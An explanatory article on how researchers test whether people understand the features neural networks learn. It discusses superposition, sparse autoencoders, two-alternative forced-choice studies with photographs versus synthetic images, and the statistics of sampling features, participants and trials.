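# Measuring whether people understand the features a neural network has learned

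## What a learned feature is and what counts as understanding it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training adjusts a very large number of settings in these layers until the outputs are good, so nobody writes the network's rules by hand or fully knows how the finished network works. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Much of this research breaks the network's internal numbers into pieces called features, each of which seems to stand for one thing, such as a colour or a dog's snout. Researchers often report that the features they found are "interpretable", meaning that a person can understand them. This is a claim about people as well as networks, so experimenters can test it on people.

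### Features and activations

Each neuron in a layer produces one number, its activation, for each input. A layer of 768 neurons turns a patch of a photograph into 768 numbers, which you can picture as a point in a space with 768 axes. A feature is a direction in that space, and its activation measures how strongly it responds to the input. The further the point lies along the direction, the higher the activation. A single neuron can also count as a feature, because its axis is a direction. Researchers also use the words unit, latent and dictionary element, and in each case they treat the activation as one meaningful quantity.

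Researchers disagree about whether a feature must mean something to humans. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that humans understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It leans towards the last, partly because a network might learn a chemical structure that helps it predict how proteins fold but that no chemist yet understands. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) takes the opposite and more practical approach of defining features by what people can discern. For a study of human understanding, a definition that doesn't require such understanding is safer, because if only understandable directions count as features, people can understand every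 feature by definition.

### Why one neuron responds to several things

Individual neurons often don't have a single meaning. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* describes a neuron in an image network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. But a neuron can respond to varied images and still have one meaning. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) contrasts a neuron that responds to apples, sports scenes and net-like patterns with another that responds to elliptical shapes across many kinds of object. A person who looks only for objects would wrongly conclude that the second neuron is polysemantic too.

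The leading explanation for why one neuron responds to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and wheels have the direction (0.8, 0.6) while cat faces have the direction (0.8, −0.6). A photograph with a clear wheel gives the activations (8, 6), and one with a cat gives (8, −6). The first neuron's activation is 8 in both cases, so the images that activate it most strongly will include both wheels and cats. The wheel feature can be measured instead by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the wheel direction and adding the results. The wheel photograph scores 8 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.6 = 10, and the cat photograph scores 8 × 0.8 − 6 × 0.6 = 2.8. This distinguishes the two, though imperfectly, because the cat still scores above zero. If printed text had the direction (−1, 0), the two neurons would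 represent three features.

The drawback is interference, such as the 2.8 that a cat produces along the wheel direction in this example. Interference matters little when features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs, because two features then seldom appear together. Large layers also have room for far more features than the example suggests. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions, the networks kept only the two most important features when all five were common, but kept all five when each was absent 90% of the time. The idea is still a hypothesis for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which polysemantic neurons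 arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### How dictionary methods pull features apart

If superposition is roughly right, the remedy is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that learns them from the first network's activations. Its encoder takes the layer's list of numbers, h, and computes a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds h from z as a weighted sum of directions, one direction for each entry. In the standard version, training minimises

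‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilding. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z and so pushes most of them to zero, while λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of z is the activation of one candidate feature. Some SAEs drop the second term and simply keep the largest few entries. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used that kind on six vision models, with ten times as many features as neurons (7,680 in most of the models) and no more than 38 active for any patch of an image.

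Non-negative matrix factorisation is another way to learn such a "dictionary" of directions. It approximates a table of activations, with one row for each image, as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries. One holds the directions, and the other holds the amount of each direction in each image. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, applied this method to two image networks and had 481 people judge the results. The participants recognised the pattern behind a dictionary direction more reliably than the pattern behind a neuron, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers.

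Neither procedure optimizes for human understanding. An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately from very few entries and still yield directions that make no sense to anyone. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on the interpretability of SAE features inconclusive. In their tests on vision models, the usual technical measures of quality did not correlate with one another or with an automatic interpretability score that they had validated in a user study. Whether people understand a feature therefore has to be tested with people, and the question must first be made more precise, because "understand" covers several abilities.

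### Four things a person may be able to do

Suppose a researcher looks at the nine photographs that most strongly activate an SAE feature. They show a bus, a tractor, a delivery van and several bicycles. Every one of these objects is a vehicle, has wheels and contains round shapes, so the photographs fit at least three explanations of the feature. To distinguish between the explanations, the researcher needs new images of things that have only some of these properties.

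| New image | Active if the feature is "wheels"? | Active if it is "vehicles"? | Active if it is "round shapes"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parked motorcycle | yes | yes | yes |
| Rowing boat | no | yes | no |
| Tyre against a wall | yes | no | yes |
| Wall clock | no | no | yes |

The weakest form of understanding is the feeling that a feature makes sense. Suppose the feature responds to wheels. Someone might glance at the nine photographs, decide that it responds to vehicles, and be satisfied with that wrong answer. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned that a striking picture can produce a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful to the network. They retell a case in which a neuron responds to images of random static, but a method that computes the "optimal" image for it may return a plain grey square, which looks clear but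 is misleading. Confidence can also be misleading when comparing whole models. In the 2026 comparison by Colin and colleagues, the model whose features people described most confidently came near the bottom on the measures of understanding.

Recognising new inputs that activate the feature is a different ability, and tests of it have right and wrong answers. Our confident observer will pass some of them. Asked to choose between the motorcycle and an empty meadow, the observer correctly picks the motorcycle, but given the tyre and the rowing boat, the observer wrongly picks the boat. A correct choice therefore shows only that the person's idea separates those two images, and a wrong idea can score well on easy pairs. This limits what we can conclude from high scores, such as the 92% correct, against 50% for guessing, that *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art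 Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports for people choosing between images from the two extremes of a feature's range.

A person can learn to recognize a feature before they can describe it accurately. Imagine that a feature activates only for wheels seen at a slant and half in shadow. After nine examples, a person might sort new photographs well but still describe the feature only as "wheels", which would mislead anyone relying on that description. Paulo and Belrose (2025) use this distinction in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp it intuitively and so tell activating examples from the rest, whether or not a short phrase exists for it. Conversely, a person may find the right word without knowing whether the feature also activates for steering wheels or cogs.

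The fourth ability is to predict how the feature's activation changes when someone alters the input. If someone covers the wheels of the bus, a person who thinks the feature detects vehicles will expect little change, because the bus is still plainly a bus. But the activation of a wheel feature should fall almost to zero. Even the correct name may not be enough to predict the effect of a change. If the feature responds mostly to the dark ring of the tyre and hardly at all to the spokes, "wheels" is a fair label, but someone who knows only the label can't tell what painting out the spokes would do.

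People seem to find it hard to tell what in an image activates a unit. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took images that strongly activated a unit and made two copies of each, with a square patch covered in a different place in each copy. Participants chose which copy still activated the unit more. With example images to learn from, they were right 66% to 68% of the time, depending on the kind of image, compared with 60% without any. In the recognition experiment by Borowski and colleagues, on the same type of network, people without such images were close to guessing, and with good ones they were right more than 90% of the time. The two studies differ in their units and participants, so the contrast is only rough, but it is large enough to suggest that people can recognise images that strongly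 activate a feature without knowing what in them activates it.

### From what people report to what they can tell apart

For years the field relied mostly on the first of the four abilities, the only one for which others cannot check whether a person is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that evaluation rested largely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". One experiment they proposed instead was forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The correct answer is the model's actual output, even when the model is mistaken, so if it labels a wall clock as a wheel, a person who understands the model will say "wheel".

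Doshi-Velez and Kim also described counterfactual simulation, in which people say what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) used a version that is easier to run at scale, in which people see edited inputs and predict the model's output. Borowski and colleagues applied forward simulation inside the network by asking people to predict a feature's activation rather than the final output. The two-alternative tasks in feature studies are easy to confuse with what Doshi-Velez and Kim call "binary forced choice". In binary forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations, which records a preference, whereas in the feature tasks they pick the input that activates the feature, and their answer can be checked against the network.

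Experiments of this sort belong to psychophysics, the measurement of how physical stimuli relate to what observers perceive. An audiologist plays faint tones and records which ones the patient detects, rather than asking patients to rate their own hearing. Similarly, an experimenter studying features asks people "which of these activates it?" many times, instead of "does this make sense to you?"

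The basic unit is the trial, one question with one answer. In a typical trial, the judge first sees reference examples, inputs that convey what the feature responds to (the nine photographs of vehicles). The judge then answers a question about a new input, called the query, or chooses between two queries. The chance level is the score expected from pure guessing, which is 50% with two options and 20% with five. Scores mean little without it. Human judges in the study by Paulo and Belrose averaged 65% at finding the odd one out among five pieces of text, which is much better than 65% on a choice between two. Scores from only a few trials can also mislead, since someone who guesses on ten two-choice trials will get seven or more right about 17% of the time. And people can beat the chance level without learning anything about the feature, as participants did when they scored 60% without reference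 images.

All this makes it possible for a claim about understanding to be proved wrong. Leavitt and Morcos asked for falsifiable tests because they had seen appealing methods stay in use without them. Their main example was the saliency map, a heat map that is supposed to show which parts of an image mattered to a network's decision. Many of these maps looked nearly the same after experimenters had reset the network's settings to random values, so they could hardly have been showing what the network had learned. The maps had convinced people partly because they highlighted edges, which people find important anyway. The claim "this feature is interpretable" has a similar problem, because no result would contradict it. An afternoon's experiment could disprove a more specific claim, such as "people who have seen these nine photographs will pick the tyre over the rowing boat in more than half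 of trials."

### When a feature activates and what it does

Every task described so far, including the one with covered patches, concerns when a feature activates. A judge could score perfectly on these tasks without knowing how the activation affects the network's output. The network might detect wheels but not use them to classify a picture as a bus. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about vision models, noting that a coherent set of top images may not establish that the feature influences anything downstream. Leavitt and Morcos cite a well-known neuron in a language network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When researchers disabled it, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed.

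Barez and colleagues' definition therefore requires that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and affect what the model does with it. To test for this causal effect, a researcher switches off the "wheels" feature while the bus stays fully visible and checks whether the model's answer changes.

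## Choosing the features, the participants and the number of trials

Testing every feature in a network usually costs too much. GoogLeNet, a fairly small image network, has about 7,000 units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) estimated in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that testing them all would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They wanted to compare nine networks, so they tested 84 units from each. The meaning of the average score from such a sample depends on how the researchers chose the features, who answered, and how they divided the answers among the features.

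### Which features to test

Random sampling is the natural way to support a claim about a typical feature, but the result depends on how the sample is drawn. Zimmermann and colleagues first picked a layer at random and then a unit within it, because later layers usually contain more units and would otherwise dominate the sample. Their averages therefore describe the typical layer rather than the typical unit. Suppose an early layer has 64 features that people recognise 90% of the time, and a late layer has 512 that people recognise 70% of the time. Sampling equally from both layers gives an average of 80%, but the average over all 576 features is about 72%. Weighting each layer's score by its number of features converts the first figure to the second.

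Researchers draw their sample of features from a list, and their claim doesn't cover features missing from that list. In their 2026 comparison of vision models, Colin and colleagues left out SAE features that were active on more than 10% of image patches. Dead features, which never activate, made up 2.5% of the dictionary for one model, CLIP. Nobody can understand a feature that never responds, so researchers can reasonably leave dead features out if they report how many there were.

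A study of hand-picked features can show only that a network has some features people understand. In an extreme case, Chiaburu and colleagues selected just two SAE features for their user study, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water. Participants scored 16 patches in each of ten images per feature, which took about 25 minutes on average. The results describe the two features in detail and are useful for checking an automatic score on clear cases, but they can't be used to estimate how understandable the rest of the dictionary is.

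Hand-picking units may make a network look easier to understand than it is. Borowski and colleagues tested this by comparing nine units that researchers had picked for looking interpretable with 36 random ones. People did slightly better on the hand-picked units. The difference was not significant with natural reference images (p = 0.59) or with computer-generated ones (p = 0.18), but it was when they combined the two (p = 0.035). Their conclusion that any effect is small is plausible, but the average of nine units can easily be off by five percentage points by chance, and with natural images people were already right about 90% of the time, which left little room for a difference.

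Researchers can also choose features by their importance to the model's output. For each image, Colin and colleagues estimated how much every feature contributed to the model's classification and kept the top three. Their scores support a claim about the features the model relies on, which is what someone auditing its decisions would want to know. The scores don't describe the whole dictionary, because the sample excludes features that never contribute much to a classification.

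They also chose features using the same 559 photographs for all six models, one from each of 559 broad classes. Drawing features at random might return mostly animal features from one model and mostly textures from another. Using the same photographs makes the comparison fairer because it shows which features each model uses for the same image. But the average then depends on the photographs, and it counts a feature again each time that feature ranks in the top three for a photograph. The 1,677 trials per model covered 1,305 different features in one model but only 545 in CLIP, so CLIP's average includes far fewer distinct features.

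In their earlier comparison of neurons with dictionary directions, Colin and colleagues paired each neuron with one direction. For each of 80 neurons in each network, they learned ten directions from the 300 images that most activated it and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. The comparison supports the claim that there is usually a direction close to a given neuron that people recognise more easily. It doesn't show how well people would do on a typical direction from a dictionary learned on a whole layer, which Colin and colleagues left for future work.

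### Many features or many answers per feature

Suppose a researcher can afford 2,400 trials on one model, and people are right 80% of the time on average. Some features are easier than others, and the standard deviation of their true scores is 0.15. The researcher could test 80 features with 30 answers each, or 800 features with 3 answers each. The standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, is roughly

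√[(s² + p(1 − p)/k) / n]

for the model's mean, where n is the number of features, k the number of answers per feature, s the spread between features and p the mean accuracy. With 80 features, s² is 0.0225 and p(1 − p)/k is 0.16/30, or 0.0053. Their sum divided by 80 has a square root of 0.019. For a single feature, the error is the square root of p(1 − p)/k.

| Design | Error of the model's mean | Error for one feature |
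|---|---|---|
| 80 features × 30 answers | 0.019 | 0.07 |
| 800 features × 3 answers | 0.010 | 0.23 |

Collecting more answers about the same 80 features barely improves the precision of the mean, because most of its error comes from which features were sampled. Even unlimited answers would only reduce the error to 0.017. A three-point difference between two models is barely larger than its standard error with 80 features per model, but more than twice its standard error with 800. However, three answers about a particular feature are almost useless for judging it. A researcher who wants to find the ten worst features, or to check an automatic score feature by feature, needs more answers about each one.

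To inform this choice, Colin and colleagues ran a pilot in which they collected judgments on 80 neurons from the vision model DINOv2. They used the average as their reference and drew smaller samples from the data 200 times to see how much the average varied. With 60 neurons, its standard deviation was only 0.006, and they concluded that the estimate quickly becomes stable as more neurons are included.

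That figure underestimates the error for the whole model. The spreads indicate that the neurons were drawn without replacement, so none could appear twice in a sample. A sample of 60 out of 80 then has to resemble the 80 because it contains most of them. With this sampling, the spread with 10 neurons should be 2.05 times the spread with 30, which is the observed ratio. If neurons could repeat, the ratio would be 1.73. Working backwards gives a standard deviation between neurons of about 0.098, from which the error for the whole model can be calculated.

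| Neurons sampled | Spread in the pilot | Approximate error for the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| 30 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| 60 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| All 80 | 0 (the reference) | 0.011 |

Their comparison of breadth with depth also needs care, because the designs require different numbers of answers. They compare 30 neurons with full data, which gave a spread of 0.014, with all 80 neurons judged on one image three times, which gave 0.028. But the second design needs only 240 answers, whereas the first, with ten images and three answers per image, needs 900. A closer match to the first is all 80 neurons with ten images and one answer per image, which needs 800 answers. Its spread was 0.008, or about 0.014 after adding the error from having only 80 neurons. The 30-neuron design has a corrected error of 0.018, so the pilot favours breadth, but by less than the uncorrected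 figures suggest.

The same trade-off exists within a single feature, between more inputs and more judges per input. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, asked crowd workers to mark the images that contained a concept, such as a lizard, and compared the marks with a neuron's activations. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If 10 images in 1,000 show a lizard, such workers will correctly mark about 9 and wrongly mark about 129. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the workers' answers with an image model's estimate of how likely each picture was to contain the concept, which cut the number of answers they needed by a factor of about five. Because a small random sample may contain no lizards at all, they also used importance sampling: they more often showed images that probably mattered, and gave each of those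 answers less weight. This reduced the number of images to label by a factor of about 30. With 72 cents to spend on each explanation of a neuron, they chose 90 images and two judges per image.

### Differences between people

The budget calculation leaves out differences between participants. At 40 trials each, 2,400 trials take 60 people. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.08, these differences add an error of 0.08/√60, or about 0.010, to the mean. The total error becomes 0.021 for 80 features and 0.014 for 800, so spreading the trials over more features still reduces the error, but by less. With only three judges, the same differences would add 0.046, however many features they judged.

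*C²R* (2026), a paper on training sparse autoencoders, used three annotators to test whether a language model could stand in for human judges. Each annotator made 450 predictions about 30 features, and the model's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time. Three people may be enough for that check, but they are too few to show how well people in general understand the features.

Statisticians usually handle several sources of variation with a mixed model. It treats the chance of a correct answer as a general level for the network or condition, plus adjustments for how easy the feature is, how good the participant is and how easy the example is. The analyst regards the participants, features and examples as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. Participants and features are "crossed" because each participant judges many features and many participants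 judge each feature, so the analyst can tell a hard feature from a weak participant. Examples need their own adjustment because 30 answers about one pair of images are mostly evidence about that pair. Examples are also crossed with participants when several people see the same pair. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues reduced the problem of relying on one pair by making several trials with different images for each unit and collecting three answers to each trial.

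The standard error from a mixed model reflects how much the result might change with new people, new features and new examples. Simpler analyses often cover only one of these. Colin and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary directions by testing the difference between participants' average scores, so a significant result means that other people would probably show the same difference on the same features. Zimmermann and colleagues instead calculated their margins of error from the variation between units, which supports a claim about other units.

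### Planning the size of the study

A power analysis estimates how large a study must be to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Zimmermann and colleagues first ran a pilot on two networks, whose average scores differed by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.15. They judged a difference of ten points large enough to matter in practice. To detect it 95% of the time, with a significance threshold adjusted for five comparisons, they needed 86 units per network. They wanted 30 answers per unit, which keeps the standard error for each unit below 0.1. At 40 trials per person, 86 units would have required 64.5 people, so they settled on 84 units and 63 people.

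The pilot probably made a difference look easier to detect than it was. Its judges were the first authors and other members of their lab, and each of them judged both networks, so differences between people largely cancelled out. In the main study, different crowd workers judged each network. A study designed to detect a ten-point difference can easily miss a five-point one, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two networks are equally interpretable. Colin and colleagues took their minimum of 60 participants per condition from this analysis. The differences they found were only four to nine points, but they were still significant.

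Simulation avoids some of these problems. The researcher simulates answers that vary plausibly across participants, features and examples, runs the planned analysis on them, and counts how often it detects the difference. Zimmermann and colleagues used power simulations to plan a replication for their 2021 study, and cite *simr*, a free tool that does this for mixed models.

### Lay judges and experts

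People who know about neural networks seem to have little advantage with everyday photographs. Borowski and colleagues compared ten experts with 13 lay participants and found no significant difference (p = 0.44). The groups were small, so this doesn't rule out a modest gap. In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2021 experiment with covered patches, two of the authors did the task themselves to estimate the best performance one could expect. They did only 1% to 6% better than the crowd workers, even though they had designed the task.

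These experts knew about networks, but not necessarily about the subjects of the features. Most people may see a feature that responds to one species of warbler as "small bird", while a birdwatcher may recognise the species. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that take specialist knowledge to assess. A specialist might still understand features of medical scans or protein sequences that get a low score from lay judges.

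### Practice, attention checks and exclusions

Participants need practice because the task is unfamiliar, and a low score could otherwise mean that someone misread the instructions. Researchers differ on whether to keep giving feedback in the main trials. Borowski and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed the right answer after every trial, but Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) gave feedback only during practice. Each main trial usually concerns a new feature, so feedback mostly teaches people how to do the task. Lay participants told Borowski's team that feedback helped them learn new strategies. Scores from trials with feedback therefore come from people who have had some training, and the strategies they learned may include shortcuts.

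Catch trials have an obvious answer, so they identify people who aren't paying attention. In the catch trials of the laboratory experiments by Borowski's team, one of the two query images was a copy of a reference image. Online studies also use a pass mark for practice and time limits.

| Study | Practice | Catch trials | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, laboratory | No pass mark | 15 of 916 missed | Nobody |
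| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023, online | All correct within three attempts | At least 4 of 5 | 43% of answers |
| Colin and colleagues, neurons and directions, online | At least 5 of 9 | At least 4 of 5 | 19% of people |
| Colin and colleagues, 2026, online | At least 4 of 6 | All 4 | About 14% of people |

Some of these rules screen out fewer guessers than they appear to. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of getting at least five of nine two-choice practice trials right, a 19% chance of getting at least four of five catch trials right, and about a 9% chance of passing both checks.

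The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues had the highest rejection rate, even though they limited it to workers from six countries who had at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. They rejected people who spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions, took less than 135 or more than 2,500 seconds to finish, or chose the image in the same position more than 90% of the time. They rejected 57,310 of 133,310 answers, including 10,570 only because the worker had taken part before. Excluding those 10,570, the rejection rate was still 38%.

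Researchers should set such rules before they see the data, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with their five criteria in 2021. Otherwise they can try several cut-offs, perhaps without meaning to, and keep the one that gives the clearest result.

Rules for excluding participants change which people the result describes, even if the rules are fixed in advance. Removing someone who answers every question in one second loses nothing, because that person isn't doing the task. But someone who fails the practice trials may be trying hard and not seeing the pattern, which is what the study is meant to measure. Suppose 60 out of 100 people would score 85% and the other 40 would score 65%, for an average of 77%. If the checks admit 54 of the stronger group and 16 of the weaker one, the average rises to about 80%. That is a fair estimate of how well attentive people who have grasped the task can recognise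 the features, but it is too high for people in general.

A comparison between conditions is safer if the screening is equally strict in each. In 2021, Zimmermann and colleagues made participants repeat the practice trials until they got a whole block right, except in the condition without reference images, where the practice trials had no obvious correct answer. Part of the advantage of having reference images could therefore come from stricter selection of participants. Reporting exclusions for each condition and repeating the analysis with everyone included would help readers judge this. Zimmermann and colleagues made such a check possible for their 2023 study by publishing the rejected answers with the rest.

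## Asking people to choose between two examples

Most human tests of image features use a version of the two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task. The judge sees examples of what a feature responds to, then picks which of two new images activates it strongly. Borowski and colleagues introduced this way of testing features in 2020, and Zimmermann and colleagues used it in 2023 to compare nine networks. Scores are often high, but they depend heavily on which images the experimenter shows the judge.

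### How a trial works

Suppose again that the feature responds to wheels. An experimenter who follows the 2023 study would proceed like this:

1. Run about 1.28 million photographs through the network and record one activation for each. Many networks compute a feature's activation at every position in an image, in which case the experimenter takes the average over positions.
2. Rank the photographs by activation. To make 20 trials, take the top 200. The first 180 will serve as reference examples and the next 20 as queries. Do the same at the bottom of the ranking.
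3. Divide the 180 references into nine groups of 20, from strongest to weakest, and give each trial one image from every group. This prevents one trial from getting much stronger references than another.
4. Show the judge nine weakly activating references on the left, nine strongly activating ones on the right and two queries in the middle, one from each end of the ranking.
5. Ask which query belongs with the images on the right. The judge clicks a number from 1 (not confident) to 3 (very confident) next to one of the queries, which records the choice and the confidence together.
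6. Put a frame around the correct query as feedback, then move on to a different feature.

The feature's score is the proportion of correct answers. A query can't also be one of the references, because the judge could then answer by matching two copies of the same picture.

Judges don't need to know what a neural network is. Borowski and colleagues told lay participants that the images were the "favourites" of a computer program. Zimmermann and colleagues asked which set of references fitted the query better. The task is easy to explain, but judges are matching pictures and don't need to be able to describe the feature.

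When the question is "does this image activate the feature?", a judge who always answers "yes" gets every activating image right and every other image wrong. If the judge must instead choose between two images, one of which is always correct, a bias toward "yes" has no effect, and an analyst can convert the score into sensitivity (d′).

The confidence ratings can't replace the choices. In the 2023 study, when the references were photographs, confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks. When the references were computer-generated images, this was true for at most two networks.

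### What makes the task easier

Borowski's team wanted to know how much reference images could help under the best conditions, so they made the task easy. They took the queries from opposite ends of the ranking, set no time limit and gave feedback after every trial. They used nine references from each end because participants in a pilot had preferred nine to four. A score of 90% in this setting is close to an upper limit on how well people can use the references.

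The gap between the two queries in the feature's ranking probably matters most. Queries from opposite ends might be a row of bicycles and an empty beach, while queries from closer to the middle might be a street with one distant car and a kitchen with round plates. To choose between the second pair, a judge needs to know how the feature responds to small wheels and to other round things, which nine photographs of large wheels don't show.

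One way the weakly activating references can help is by showing what the feature is contrasted with, so that a judge who sees both ends knows which difference to look for. Borowski and colleagues measured activations before the step that sets negative values to zero, so the lowest-ranked images were ones that pushed the activation far below zero. One feature had horizontal stripes at one end of its ranking and vertical stripes at the other. Features that separated round shapes from angular ones were among the easiest to judge.

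Second, they let the judge work by elimination. If the weakly activating references are all beaches and one query is a beach, the judge can choose the other query without knowing what the feature responds to. Some participants described this strategy in interviews after the first experiment, so Borowski and colleagues ran a second one in which they varied the references.

The contrast between the strongest and weakest images may not exist for SAE features. These features are never negative and are typically zero for most images, so a huge number of images tie for the lowest activation. The "weakest" nine are then an arbitrary selection of images without the feature. An experimenter could still show them, but should draw them at random from the tied images so that they are unlikely to share a subject that the judge could use to eliminate one of the two choices.

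Borowski and colleagues also showed each participant different photographs for the same feature, which made the results depend less on particular pictures but made answers vary more. The exception was the second experiment, in which each expert saw the same photographs as a paired lay participant.

### Photographs and synthetic images

The main purpose of the 2020 study was to test feature visualization, a popular method for showing what a feature responds to. A computer starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the feature's activation. In principle, the resulting synthetic image should contain only what activates the feature. A photograph that activates a feather detector, by contrast, will probably also contain a beak, claws and some sky, and the judge can't tell which part activated the detector.

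In the first experiment, ten people who knew about neural networks judged 45 features of GoogLeNet. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% of the time with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. With no references, they were close to the chance level of 50%. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic references on the trials they got right, and more confident.

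The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the queries were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because researchers mainly want to explain how a feature behaves on natural images. That's a good answer if the aim is to predict which photographs will activate a feature, but synthetic images may still be more useful for other purposes, such as separating the effect of the feathers from that of the beak.

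The second experiment used 80 features and 23 participants. It varied whether people saw one reference or nine, and whether the references were all strongly activating or came from both ends of the activation range.

| References | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

Both kinds of extra information tended to help, and photographs did better than synthetic images in all four combinations. Going from the sparsest display to the fullest added 18 points for photographs but only 8 for synthetic images. Readers may overlook how many pictures a study showed, but that choice alone could lead two studies of the same network to report 73% and 91%.

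The fullest display was the same as in the first experiment, so the two results are comparable. The score with photographs hardly changed (92% and 91%), but the score with synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. The experiments used different features and participants, and either difference could explain the drop. The advantage of photographs is well supported, but its size is uncertain because it was 10 points in one experiment and 19 in the other.

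A low score may also be due to the references. In the first experiment, only four of the ten participants were right about the feature that was hardest with synthetic images, but nine were right when they saw photographs. The reverse was true of the feature that was hardest with photographs. Ten answers are few, but the pattern suggests that a score depends on both the feature and how it is explained. People who couldn't understand a feature from these nine pictures might still understand it from others.

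Borowski and colleagues also looked through the trials to see what made features difficult. The hard features tended to have very varied reference images, to match no familiar concept, or to depend on something tiny such as an eye. Sometimes a query image had something in common with both sets of reference images. Participants often surprised the researchers by finding the right image, and the researchers didn't know how they had done it, so a correct answer doesn't show what the participant noticed.

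### Nine networks with similar scores

By 2023, image networks had become much larger and more accurate than GoogLeNet, and there were reasons to hope they would also be easier to understand. A larger network has more room to give each feature its own unit, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of humans. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with 767 units from nine networks, which had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable settings and were trained on between about one million and 400 million images.

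Judges shown photographs as references were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. They did no better with any of the newer networks than with GoogLeNet, from 2014, and did worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), the most modern designs in the comparison. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60% to 85% but had no clear relationship with how often these judges were right.

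Synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs for every network on which Zimmermann and colleagues tested them. One of these networks had been trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image that fool a network. The researchers had hoped for better results from it because such training was supposed to produce cleaner synthetic images. Judges did significantly better with its synthetic images than with the ordinary version's, but photographs were still far more useful.

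Although the averages were similar, judges were nearly always right about some units within a single network and close to guessing on others. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a simple property that would predict which units were easy. They tested how concentrated a unit's activation was within an image and how rarely the unit was active, but neither was reliably related to the scores.

All these trials used queries from the extreme ends of the ranking, so the 80% figure might reflect how easy it is to tell extremes apart rather than how well judges understand the units.

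### Making the queries less extreme

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. They kept the same references but took the queries from closer to the middle of the ranking. At the "medium" level, the strongly activating query came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so 99% of images activated the unit less. The "hard" and "very hard" levels used the 95th and 85th percentiles.

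Even the harder queries are unusual images. The table shows roughly where the stronger query ranks among 1.28 million photographs. The last column gives the chance that two random photographs would be at least as extreme as the pair in the trial, assuming the weaker query is as far from the bottom of the ranking as the stronger one is from the top.

| Level | Rank of the stronger query | Random pairs at least as extreme |
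|---|---|---|
| Easy | 181st to 200th | 1 in 20 million |
| Medium (99th percentile) | about 12,800th | 1 in 5,000 |
| Hard (95th percentile) | about 64,000th | 1 in 200 |
| Very hard (85th percentile) | about 192,000th | 1 in 22 |

Accuracy fell sharply as soon as the queries moved from "easy" to "medium". With synthetic references, it dropped almost to 50%. Zimmermann and colleagues left synthetic references out of the harder levels because scores with them were already fairly low at the easy level. With photographs, accuracy continued to fall as the queries became less extreme. This held for nearly all the units. Only 63 units were tested at every level because of a mistake, but restricting the analysis to those units gave the same pattern.

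The units that were easiest at the extremes didn't reliably stay easy. A unit's initial score had little to do with how much it fell, so an experimenter can't use the easy task to find units that people understand across a unit's whole range of activation. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that the scores of about 80% make the networks look far more interpretable than they are.

A score on extreme examples measures understanding of only those examples, because someone who mistakes the wheel feature for a vehicle feature will still get the easy pairs right. Images that expose such mistakes are more common further down the ranking. A network also uses a feature on images outside the 200 that activate it most strongly. If the feature influences decisions about ordinary photographs, understanding it includes knowing how it behaves on them.

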